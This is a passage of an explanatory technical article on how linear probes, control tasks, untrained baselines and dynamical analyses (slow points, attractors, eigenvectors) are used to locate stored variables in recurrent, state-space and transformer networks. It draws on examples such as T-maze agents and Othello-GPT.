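# Linear probes and dynamical methods for locating information stored in neural network states

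## Hidden states, stored variables and what it means to locate one

A neural network processes a sequence, such as a text or a stream of camera images, step by step. Information near the start often matters only much later, so the network has to retain it through the steps between. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks want to find that information among the thousands or millions of numbers that make up the network's activity. They have several methods, which do not always locate it in the same place.

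The T-maze is about the simplest case. An agent starts at one end of a corridor and receives a cue, left or right, on its first step only. It walks down the corridor, where no observation contains the cue, and at the junction it has to turn the way the cue indicated. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) traces the task to Bakker (2001). If the corridor is fifty steps long and the agent still turns correctly, where did it keep the cue?

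In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a version of this task in which corridors follow one another and each starts with a new cue. The same group had introduced this version in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The agent stores information in an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, whose output vector has 256 numbers, and in a bank of ten memory slots of the same width. A learned gate mixes what the agent retrieves from the slots with the LSTM vector, and the mixture determines the action.

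To find the cue, the researchers used linear probes, which are linear regressions or classifiers trained to predict a variable from frozen activations. In corridors of fifty steps, the probes recovered the cue from the slots with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.99 at each of five positions, where chance is 0.5, and from the LSTM vector with an accuracy of 1.00. By that test, both stores held the cue. Preventing the slots from influencing the action lowered the success rate by 0.24 over twenty such corridors. Doing the same to the LSTM vector instead left a success rate of at most 0.26 on any of three tasks. Two of those tasks end in a single choice between left and right, where guessing would succeed about half the time, so the policy was probably failing because its inputs were unlike any it had met in training, and not only because it lacked the cue.

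The question has no one-word answer, even for a small agent in a corridor, partly because it is vague.

### The hidden state and the variable in it

Write x(t) for the input at step t and h(t) for everything the network carries into that step. In the notation of Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, the network's update is

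h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)).

The hidden state h is the vector or matrix of activations that a network carries from one step to the next. It excludes anything the network computes and discards within a step. In the T-maze, the cue appears only in x(1), so any information about the cue that the agent uses to turn correctly at the junction must have passed through h.

The output at one step is not enough to identify the state. *Geometric state space, memory representation and architectures* (2026) makes this point for memories that amount to a fitted regression rule, where two different memories can give the same rule now but different rules after one more word.

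A persistent state variable is a quantity that the network keeps for many steps after the input that set it has gone. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured one in bits, using networks that imitated an expert in T-mazes with corridors of 5 to 80 cells. Every successful network kept at least the minimum information (one bit for a two-way cue, two bits for a four-way cue) along the whole corridor and none after the junction. Several kept up to half a bit more than the minimum.

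The variable to probe for must be chosen carefully, because agents can solve the same task by storing different information. In another of the ALER tasks, the corridor may contain a marker that reverses the cue. An agent can store the original cue and whether it has crossed a marker, or it can flip the stored cue at the marker and keep only the result. Both agents turn correctly, but a probe for the original cue can perform poorly on the second. On the hardest set of markers, Shchendrigin and colleagues found the original cue in the slots (0.85) and the flags that track the markers mainly in the LSTM vector (0.70 and 0.64), which they interpreted as a division of labour. However, the probe for the original cue scored higher on the LSTM vector (0.98) than on the slots, so the probe results alone are weak evidence for that division.

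### What carries the state in each architecture

In a simple recurrent network, the hidden state is one vector. An LSTM has two, an output vector and a cell vector. An analysis that records only one can miss information stored in the other.

Mamba-type networks, a group that includes state-space and linear-attention models, carry matrices. Each layer has many heads, and each head keeps a matrix S. For every token (a word or piece of a word) the head computes a key vector k and a value vector v, and adds their product to the matrix:

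S(t) = Φ(t) S(t−1) + β(t) k(t) v(t)ᵀ.

The number β sets how strongly the head writes, and Φ determines what is kept of the old matrix. In Mamba-2, Φ scales down the whole matrix by a single factor. In Gated DeltaNet, it also erases part of what was stored under the current key. The head reads by multiplying Sᵀ by a query vector, which returns a blend of the values whose keys resemble the query.

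In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a current language model, these matrices hold about 28 million numbers per request, according to the dimensions in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the median head, a single direction holds 85% of the state's energy (the sum of its squared entries). This direction is nearly the same for unrelated prompts, so most of the state is not a record of the prompt. When Ma and colleagues removed this component, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.073 nats per token, but when they replaced it with its average over other prompts, the loss rose by only 0.002. This means the later computation needs the component but hardly uses any prompt-specific information in it.

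In a transformer, by contrast, each token starts as a vector, and every layer adds something to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this running sum, called the residual stream, and the attention heads that read from earlier positions and write to the current one. For each token, every attention layer stores a key and a value in a cache. The next token's residual stream starts from that token's own vector, so earlier tokens can affect it only through the cache. The cache is therefore the hidden state. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) treats the transformer as a recurrent network whose hidden state has no size limit, and *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes the update with the cache as the memory and the final residual stream as the current step's computation.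 But many transformer papers, including *Beyond Speedup* (2026), use "hidden state" for the activation at a single token and keep the cache separate.

If a probe finds the cue in the residual stream at token 50, the cue may not have been stored there, because attention may have just fetched it from token 1. Persistence in the cache is also hard to interpret. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states as a formal property that later tokens do not change the activations at earlier positions, so everything in a full cache persists, including the entries for the text itself. The question is then whether the network keeps a value it has computed, such as a running count, or recomputes it from the old entries each time.

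Many production models now combine the two designs. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one layer in four uses attention and the others store information in matrices, so a cue could be in either kind of layer or in both.

### Which tensor, which layer, which time step

The most basic way to say where information is stored is to name the tensor, or array of activations, that holds it. Picking the wrong one is easy. A Mamba block returns its own output and the running residual as separate tensors, and the true residual stream after the block is their sum. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that the residual alone differs from the true stream by a relative distance of 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. A researcher who fits a probe on one and intervenes on the other is comparing different quantities, and will get no error message. Neuroscience has a similar problem. *Activity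 Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory* (2026) discusses models in which temporary changes in the synapses hold a memory while the neurons are silent, so a recording of the firing would miss it.

Locating a variable can also mean finding the layer that holds it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) trained probes on a transformer that fills grids with digits, then tested each probe on layers it had not been trained on. Information about which digits each part of the grid already contained was absent in the early layers, appeared at layer 4 and kept the same form through layer 7. The layer identified can depend on the measurement. In every pretrained model Jiang examined, the layer where a probe reads best comes several blocks after the one where deleting the probe's direction does the most harm.

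A layer may also store little of what it computes. Ma and colleagues point out that a deep layer's only lasting output at a prompt token is what it writes to its cache or matrix. When they computed the deep layers' writes from a shallower layer's residual stream, the model's next-token distribution changed by less than 0.1 nats. Predicting the next token directly from that shallower layer was off by 6.8 to 11.1 nats. So most of the deep layers' computation is used to predict the next token rather than to store information.

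Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, warn against confusing the order of layers with time. Successive layers are stages of one prediction, whereas persistence concerns whether information lasts across successive tokens. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) gives an example from V-JEPA 2, a video model with an encoder for what is visible and a predictor for what is not. When an object went behind a cover, the predictor's probability that it was still present fell below chance between the first two-frame slot and the second, about a quarter of a second later. The probability fell below chance at all three model sizes tested, dropping from 0.92 to 0.00 in ViT-H. The encoder's activations still indicated the object's presence perfectly. Any answer to whether the model keeps the hidden object therefore has to specify which part of the model is meant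 and at what time.

### Directions and eigenvectors

Within one tensor, at one layer and one time step, a variable usually doesn't have its own unit. Researchers therefore look for a direction, or for a subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. If u is a vector of length 1, the dot product u·h, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far the hidden state h extends along u. The projection of h onto u is (u·h)u, and removing that direction from h leaves h − (u·h)u.

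A stored variable has a read direction and a write direction. The read direction is the vector whose dot product with the hidden state gives the variable's value. The write direction is the vector along which the hidden state moves when only the stored value changes. Eigenvectors explain why the two directions can differ.

Suppose a hidden state h* is a fixed point, which the update leaves unchanged, or a slow point, which it leaves almost unchanged. Close to h*, and with no new input, the update approximately multiplies the displacement d = h − h* by a matrix J, so d(t+1) ≈ J d(t). A right eigenvector r of J is a pattern that this multiplication only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue, so J r = λr. After k steps, a displacement along r has been multiplied by λᵏ. Over the fifty steps of the corridor, an eigenvalue of 0.9 leaves half a percent of the pattern and one of 0.99 leaves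 60%. A pattern whose eigenvalue has a magnitude close to 1 is called a slow mode.

A left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ. It describes a measurement and not a pattern: at each step the quantity ℓ·d gets multiplied by λ, whatever else the state is doing. If λ = 1, the network conserves that quantity. A network with two units is enough to see the difference. Let

d₁(t+1) = d₁(t) + 0.5 d₂(t) and d₂(t+1) = 0.5 d₂(t).

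A state that starts at (0, 1) moves to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and eventually settles at (1, 0). The two units always sum to 1, so the left eigenvector for λ = 1 is (1, 1). The state settles along the first unit, so the right eigenvector is (1, 0). If the stored variable is this sum, its read direction is (1, 1) and its write direction is (1, 0), 45 degrees apart.

The same algebra gives the fate of an input. For the linearised network, Maheswaranathan and colleagues write the effect of an input after k further steps as a sum over all the modes:

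Σ λᵏ r (ℓ · b).

Here b is the immediate push that the input gives the state. The left eigenvector sets how much of the push enters each mode, the eigenvalue sets how long it lasts there, and the right eigenvector sets where in the state it ends up. Each eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time constant of 1/|log|λ||. In an LSTM trained on restaurant and shop reviews averaging about 175 words, the slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words.

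### Decodable, persistent and causally used

People who say that a network "stores" something may be making any of three claims.

A variable is decodable if a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations on held-out data. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) fits linear probes to a drone controller's LSTM on 250 random seeds and scores them on 250 others. The usual score for numerical variables is R², the share of the variable's variance that the prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. A claim that a variable is decodable has to state the kind of probe, because the result can depend on it. *Grid or Nodes?* (2026) looked for hidden blocks in the grid-shaped memory of a video model. A linear probe with 1,282 parameters, applied to one cell at a time, found 66% of them,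 while a convolutional probe applied to the whole grid found 89%. However, the convolutional probe had 7 million parameters, more than half as many as the video model, and was partly computing the positions itself.

A variable persists if it stays in the hidden state for many steps after its input has gone. It is causally used if changing its value inside the network changes later behaviour in the way the value predicts. Shchendrigin and colleagues' experiment falls short of this second definition. The success rate fell when they cut the slots off from the action, which showed that the policy depends on what it reads from the slots as a whole, but not that the stored cue steers the turn. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) comes closer by replacing part of a language model's state with the state from a different history of moved objects. The model then gave the object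 locations from that other history, and could still report what its own text said.

Each claim can hold without the other two. Suppose the first input contains a cue c and a coin toss s, each either +1 or −1.

- Decodable only: the network copies c into a unit, wipes the unit at the next step, and has no connection from it to the action.
- Persistent only: the network keeps s in one unit and the product sc in another for good, but never consults them. The cue is recoverable, since s times sc equals c. Yet neither unit correlates with c, so a linear regression on the pair has an R² of 0.
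- Causally used only: the network holds s and sc for a single step, multiplies them to choose its next action, and wipes both. Reversing the sign of sc reverses the action, although a linear regression would never have found the cue and it is gone one step later.

Trained networks can also store information without learning to read it out. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) studied matrix-memory networks that had to recall which value went with which key. Some never learned the task and answered about 3% of queries correctly, yet a linear probe recovered about 52% of the pairs from their memory. With the wrong key, the probe recovered about 5%, so chance does not explain the 52%.

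A variable can be decodable from a network's state even without training. *LOCI* (2026) recovered a camera's angle from a video model's matrix state with an R² of 0.946, and did about as well on an untrained copy that received the camera geometry in the same way. A strong causal effect from one component also does not show that the component stores a fact. As Salehjahromi and colleagues note, the effect may only mark an important step in a distributed process.

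The three approaches to finding a stored variable differ in where they start. With a linear probe, the researcher chooses the variable first and fits a weighted sum of activations that predicts it. With dynamical methods, the researcher starts from the update F and looks for the patterns and quantities that it preserves, whether or not anyone has named them. In a transplant test, the researcher copies all or part of the hidden state from a donor run into a recipient run, lets the recipient continue, and checks whether it now behaves according to the donor's value of the variable.

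## The case for linear probes

Fitting a linear probe requires only recorded activations and a label for each one. The procedure is short, but a careless split of the data can invalidate the results.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Take the agent in the T-maze, and code the cue as +1 for right and −1 for left. The researcher freezes the agent's weights, runs many episodes, and records the hidden state at one layer and one time step of each, say step 30. These states become the rows of a matrix H, with one row per episode and one column per unit. The cues form a vector s. After subtracting the training averages from both, the researcher looks for weights w that bring Hw close to s. Ridge regression minimises

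‖Hw − s‖² + λ‖w‖²,

and the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀs.

The penalty λ keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe on a state with more units than there are episodes can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight along each principal direction of the recorded states by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ² is the sum of the states' squared values along that direction. This factor is close to zero where σ² is much smaller than λ, so a heavily penalised probe can miss a value that the network stores along those directions. The researcher should choose λ using only the training episodes.

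The score comes from episodes that played no part in the fit:

R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²,

where ŝ is the probe's prediction and s̄ is the mean. For a variable with a few discrete values, researchers usually fit a logistic regression and report accuracy. Repeating the fit at every layer and time step gives a map of where and when the variable is decodable.

The train-test split matters most when the researcher pools time steps. Two hundred episodes of fifty steps give 10,000 states but only 200 independent cues. Consecutive states within an episode are often almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training states into the test set, and a probe can score well by recognising the episode. All the states from an episode therefore have to go into the same set. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*,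 probed states from chains of written reasoning and divided the questions into five groups, so that they never tested a probe on a chain used to train it.

### Why restrict the probe to a weighted sum?

The usual defence of linear probes is that the next layer can compute the same weighted sum. Each unit in that layer starts by taking the dot product of its input weights with the state, so if a probe finds weights that recover the cue, the unit could have learned the same weights in training. A large nonlinear probe offers no such assurance, because it may be doing part of the computation itself. Even when a linear probe succeeds, the next layer may not actually read the value.

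A probe also needs no model of the dynamics. The researcher doesn't have to find fixed points or differentiate the update, and can use the same few lines of code on a small LSTM and on a language model with billions of parameters.

Probes can also find information that a model's behaviour does not reveal. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied states from a language model's reasoning chains into runs where the same model had to answer immediately, and labelled each state by whether the model then answered correctly. A linear probe predicted this label from the state with an average score of 0.84 over 25 tasks for LLaMA 3.1 8B. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one, so chance is 0.5. On multistep arithmetic the score was 0.88, although the model got only 0.4% of those questions right when it answered immediately.

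### Two recall failures with different causes

A model that fails to recall something may never have stored it, or may have stored it but failed to read it. Its output alone doesn't show which happened. Two studies from 2026 used probes to distinguish the two cases and reached opposite diagnoses.

The first is Aquino-Michaels's study of matrix-memory networks that failed to recall key-value pairs still decodable from their memories. The networks had only about 78,000 parameters, and four fifths of the tokens in each sequence were noise. To decode a pair, Aquino-Michaels multiplied the memory matrix at query time by the key vector the network had used to write the pair, then used ridge regression to predict the value from the result. He scored the regression on new sequences. To check that the probe was not picking up just any value in the sequence, he repeated the procedure with the key of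 a different pair.

| Networks | Queries answered correctly | Decoded with the right key | Decoded with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failed, ordinary read | about 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| 7 failed, modified read | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 successful, ordinary read | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| 9 successful, modified read | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

The modified read evens out the strengths of the patterns in the memory matrix before the network reads from it. The decoding result fits the training experiments. A write rule that kept the memory in better condition led to success in 2 of 16 runs, against 3 of 16 for the ordinary network, while the modified read led to success in 9. (Removing the decay in the learning rate led to success in 8, so the read was not the only thing that could help.)

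The failed networks also stored less than the successful ones, so reading was not their only problem. The probe also had an advantage over them, because Aquino-Michaels supplied the right key, while the failed networks had not learned to produce a suitable query. Even so, the successful networks with the ordinary read answered 93.3% of queries while the probe decoded 88.4%, so the probe's accuracy was not an upper limit.

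Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found the opposite problem in two Mamba-2 language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a person's name, then a phonebook, and then asked for that person's number. Since the name came first, the model needed to keep only one number, so the size of its state should not have limited it. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

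To find out where the information was lost, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained probes to predict the right profession from the recurrent state at later entries. They fitted each probe on 12,000 prompts. Each layer's state has 1,048,576 numbers, so each probe had about 21 million weights and could fit its training data in many ways. However, their conclusion depends on comparing prompts with and without the extra word, using the same kind of probe and scoring it on new prompts. The probes decoded the profession more accurately, and from earlier layers, when the prompt included the extra word. The state contained less of the answer when the model failed, so the researchers looked for the fault in how the model wrote information to the state.

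A Mamba layer computes a gate, Δ, from the current token's representation. This gate sets both how much of the old state is kept (Φ = exp(ΔA), where A is a learned constant) and how strongly the layer writes the new token (β = Δ). A large Δ nearly overwrites the state with the new token, while a small one mostly keeps the state and adds little of the new token. Yarden and colleagues recorded Δ at the ten digits of the right phone number in the run with the extra word, then copied those values into the run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the run with the word. Copying the values in the other direction lowered accuracy to the level of the run without the word. Multiplying the gates at those digits by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

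More probes showed why the gates were wrong. With the extra word, a probe could detect within one or two layers, from a token's representation, that the entry was the right one. Without the word, this took nearly ten layers, and the gates took several more to reflect it. By then, some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number had already written their output. The probes guided the search, and the causal evidence came from the copied gates.

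### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a probe finding something that a network uses is a transformer trained on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on the move lists of 20 million random games. The input gave only the names of the squares played, not the state of the board. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. The rate was still only 0.02% when they removed from training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games don't explain the performance.

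Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% or more on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, and the team concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6%. To see why the change helped, let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let p be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when mp = +1. The network represents m along a direction, but colour depends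 on the product of m and p, so a linear probe cannot recover colour from m and p, just as it could not recover the cue from the coin toss and the product.

The probe's direction also worked as an edit. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for "mine" to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They found an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had got 0.12 with a more complicated method that adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe reported the new board. Theirs even worked for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The board is causally used, then, and a probe found it. (Probe weights do not make good edits in every network.)

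A linear readout of the residual stream splits into one contribution per component, so the researchers could also trace where the information came from. The probe for empty squares scored 76.8% before the first layer's attention heads wrote to the stream and 98.9% immediately after, which means those heads supplied most of the information the probe had lacked.

Later work supports the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reproduced the accuracies and found that the linear probe worked even on a one-layer version of the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy at recovering the board without supervision. But the network may not rely only on the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct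 moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board.

Othello-GPT doesn't provide evidence of storage. Li and colleagues edited only the activations at the latest move, and neither team tested whether the network keeps a board from one move to the next. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer that updated its board move by move would need about as many layers as the game has moves, up to sixty, and this one has eight. It probably recomputes much of the board at each move from cached information about earlier moves. The board is therefore decodable and causally used, but it may not be a persistent state variable.

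### An architectural reason to expect linear readouts

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a weighted sum can recover so much from a deep nonlinear network because the architecture requires it. Transformers pass information through several linear maps, including the part of an attention head that determines what gets copied from another position and the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each possible token.

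Call such a map W. Suppose that some fixed combination φ of its outputs gives the value of a feature f in every context:

φᵀW h = g(f).

Setting w = Wᵀφ turns the left side into w·h. Two contexts with the same value of f must then have the same w·h, so their states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The same direction w therefore works in every context.

The proof is correct about the direction w, but its premise already contains most of the conclusion. It assumes that a linear map reads the feature consistently, and the existence of a fixed direction follows in two lines. A researcher can't use the argument to determine whether the cue in a particular network is a feature of this kind. The substantive claim is that much of what transformers compute has to pass through such maps.

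Saurez and colleagues tested that claim by training a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So without a linear output layer, the transformer could still learn a linearly readable form, but it didn't have to.

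They also say the argument may not cover features that act through nonlinear gating, such as those that determine where an attention head attends. This exception is important for memory, since a stored rule might only control what a network attends to or overwrites. But the exception may be narrower than it sounds, because Mamba's gate is a linear projection followed by a fixed nonlinear function. A linear probe on the gate's input is therefore still a reasonable test of what the gate can respond to.

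### Has the probe learned the task itself?

The classic objection to probing is that a high score may reflect what the probe learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves all of the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A good score would then show little more than that the input was still recoverable.

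Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising.

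This favours linear probes, but their 71.2% accuracy on random tags is still a concern. The control also changed which layer looked better. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is an unnatural and fairly trivial exercise in memorisation, because it gives each word only one tag, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random tags, since the representation also contributes by making each word's identity easy to read.

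Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort the probe needs. Imagine a sender who has the states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block uses a plain code that costs log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If the first block has t₁ labels, the total cost is

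L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block | its states, probe trained on earlier blocks).

A probe that learns the rule from a few examples can encode the labels in nearly all the later blocks with few bits, whereas one that has to memorise them keeps needing many. On ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, a large probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random ones 515. On the embeddings themselves, accuracy wrongly favoured the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still took far fewer bits, at 173 kilobits against 302.

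For a stored cue with only two values, the nearest equivalent to giving words random tags is to shuffle the cues among episodes and refit the probe. If the refitted probe still beats chance on held-out episodes, information has leaked between training and testing.

### Position and untrained networks

Shuffling labels does not catch every problem. A quantity that changes steadily over an episode, such as a count, can be predicted from the time step alone, so a probe can score well on it by reading only the time step from the network's state. A researcher can check for this by predicting the variable from the time step alone, or by fitting and scoring the probe on states from a single time step. Nanda and colleagues ran the first check on Othello. Guessing the most likely content of each square at each move number scored 61.8%, well below their probe's 99.6%. A probe on their network with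 random weights scored only 34 to 37%, so the move-number baseline was harder to beat.

The standard way to check whether training contributed to a result is to repeat the experiment on a network with random weights. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show how much difference this can make in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave a language model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations at one of them, and asked it which sentence had been altered. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations at the end of the prompt. Chance accuracy is one in nine, or 11.1%.

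After a small part of its training, the 32-billion-parameter model answered at chance while the probe scored 98.3%. By the end of training, the model had reached 89.6% and the probe 99.1%. Some of the information was there before training because the architecture carried it forward, although the early probe score, compared with chance, looks like knowledge that the model had acquired but did not yet show in its answers. Before any training, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels.

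Rubin and colleagues then removed the instructions and the question, and used three untrained networks with random weights. When the added vector was eight times the typical size of an activation, probes identified the sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. Without the added vector, they scored 11.5% and 10.9%. Blocking attention to the altered sentence eliminated the effect, so the later tokens were getting the information from that sentence's entries in the cache.

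The same experiment on the trained model shows why researchers should measure the baseline instead of assuming it. After 256 tokens the probe scored 14.3%, but it scored 14.1% with no vector added, for reasons Rubin and colleagues could not explain. Comparing 14.3% with the nominal chance rate of 11.1% would have suggested a weak trace of the altered sentence, when there was no good evidence of one.

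Aquino-Michaels compared failed networks with successful ones but not with untrained ones, so some of the 52% could be what a matrix memory stores with random weights. That seems quite plausible, since networks whose keys he froze at random values learned the task as often as ordinary ones, in 3 of 16 runs. His diagnosis that the pairs were in the memory but the network wasn't reading them holds either way. Claiming that the failed networks had learned to store the pairs would require the untrained baseline.

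## The case for analysing the network's dynamics

Dynamical methods start from the network's update function F rather than from a labelled variable. Information that lasts through a fifty-step corridor must persist through fifty applications of F, so anything the network stores over time must be something F preserves.

The calculation uses no labels, so it can't succeed by memorising them. But it leaves the researcher with a list of unnamed lasting patterns, and that list can depend on which part of the state space the researcher examined.

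### Finding slow points

With access to the weights, a researcher can search for hidden states that the update barely changes. Let

q(h) = ½|F(h) − h|²,

which is half the squared length of the step that the network takes from h. It is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, minimised q with a standard optimiser, starting from states that the network had passed through while performing its task. Running the network until it stops moving would find only the stable fixed points. Minimising q also finds saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others.

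At each point, the researcher computes the eigenvalues of the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of F. Each eigenvalue λ has a time constant, τ = −1/ln|λ|, which is the number of steps its pattern takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives about 100 and 0.999 gives about 1,000. When an eigenvalue is near 1, a small error in it greatly changes the time constant. For example, if the true eigenvalue could be anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995, the time constant could be anywhere from 66 to 200 steps.

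Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where F gives the rate of change of the state and a lasting pattern has an eigenvalue near 0. An eigenvalue μ in continuous time corresponds to λ = exp(μΔt) in discrete time with steps of length Δt.

The update also depends on the input, so the researcher must choose which input to supply during the search. Sussillo and Barak left the input out for two memory tasks in which the inputs were brief pulses. They kept it for a network that produced sine waves at a frequency set by a constant input, because the fixed points did not exist without it. For the agent in the T-maze, the natural choice is what it observes in the corridor.

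An eigenvalue of 1 is not always evidence of memory. The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀ(F(h) − h), and the search can stop wherever this gradient is zero. That includes states where the network is still moving, provided the step F(h) − h is a left eigenvector of J with eigenvalue 1, so the stopping condition itself accounts for the eigenvalue at these states. Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable example with no fixed points, in which states enter a narrow channel, slow down, and pass through. Whether such a "ghost" of a fixed point can hold a value depends on how far the state drifts before the network uses the value.

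### Points, lines, planes and rings

The simplest kind of lasting memory is a set of separate stable fixed points, or point attractors. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction.

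Sussillo and Barak found that the saddles controlled the switching between memories. As they increased the size of a pulse in small steps, the network's path came closer to a saddle, then crossed over to the other memory.

At a point attractor, every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1 because small disturbances die out in every direction. The network stores the three bits by settling at one of eight such points, so a researcher who looked only for eigenvalues near 1 would miss all three. An agent could store the T-maze cue the same way, with one attractor for left and another for right.

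Storing a continuous value requires a continuous set of fixed points. In a line attractor, the fixed points form a line. The eigenvalue along the line is 1, so the state stays wherever an input leaves it. In the other directions the eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, so the state returns to the line after a disturbance. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network for classifying reviews stored its running estimate of sentiment on an approximate line attractor. For an angle, such as the direction an animal's head is facing, the natural shape is a ring.

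Storing two continuous values requires a two-dimensional surface of states. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which requires storing both. The slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet. At each one, two modes had eigenvalues close to zero in continuous time, and the other 98 decayed quickly. A trial took about 30 seconds of simulated time, but drift along the sheet was so slow that they ran the network for 1,000 seconds to map it.

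To test whether the linear description was good enough, they replaced the network with a series of linear systems, using the Jacobian of the nearest slow point at every moment. After a new pulse, the network has to move the latest value into the place of the previous one and store the new value. For pulses between −1 and 1, the linear version reproduced the move with a mean squared error of 0.074 and the storing of the new value more accurately, with an error of 0.0067.

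### How a network can represent evidence and still ignore it

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) give probably the best-known argument for this approach in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They showed monkeys a field of moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. Each display contained evidence about both, so the monkeys had to use the cued kind and ignore the other.

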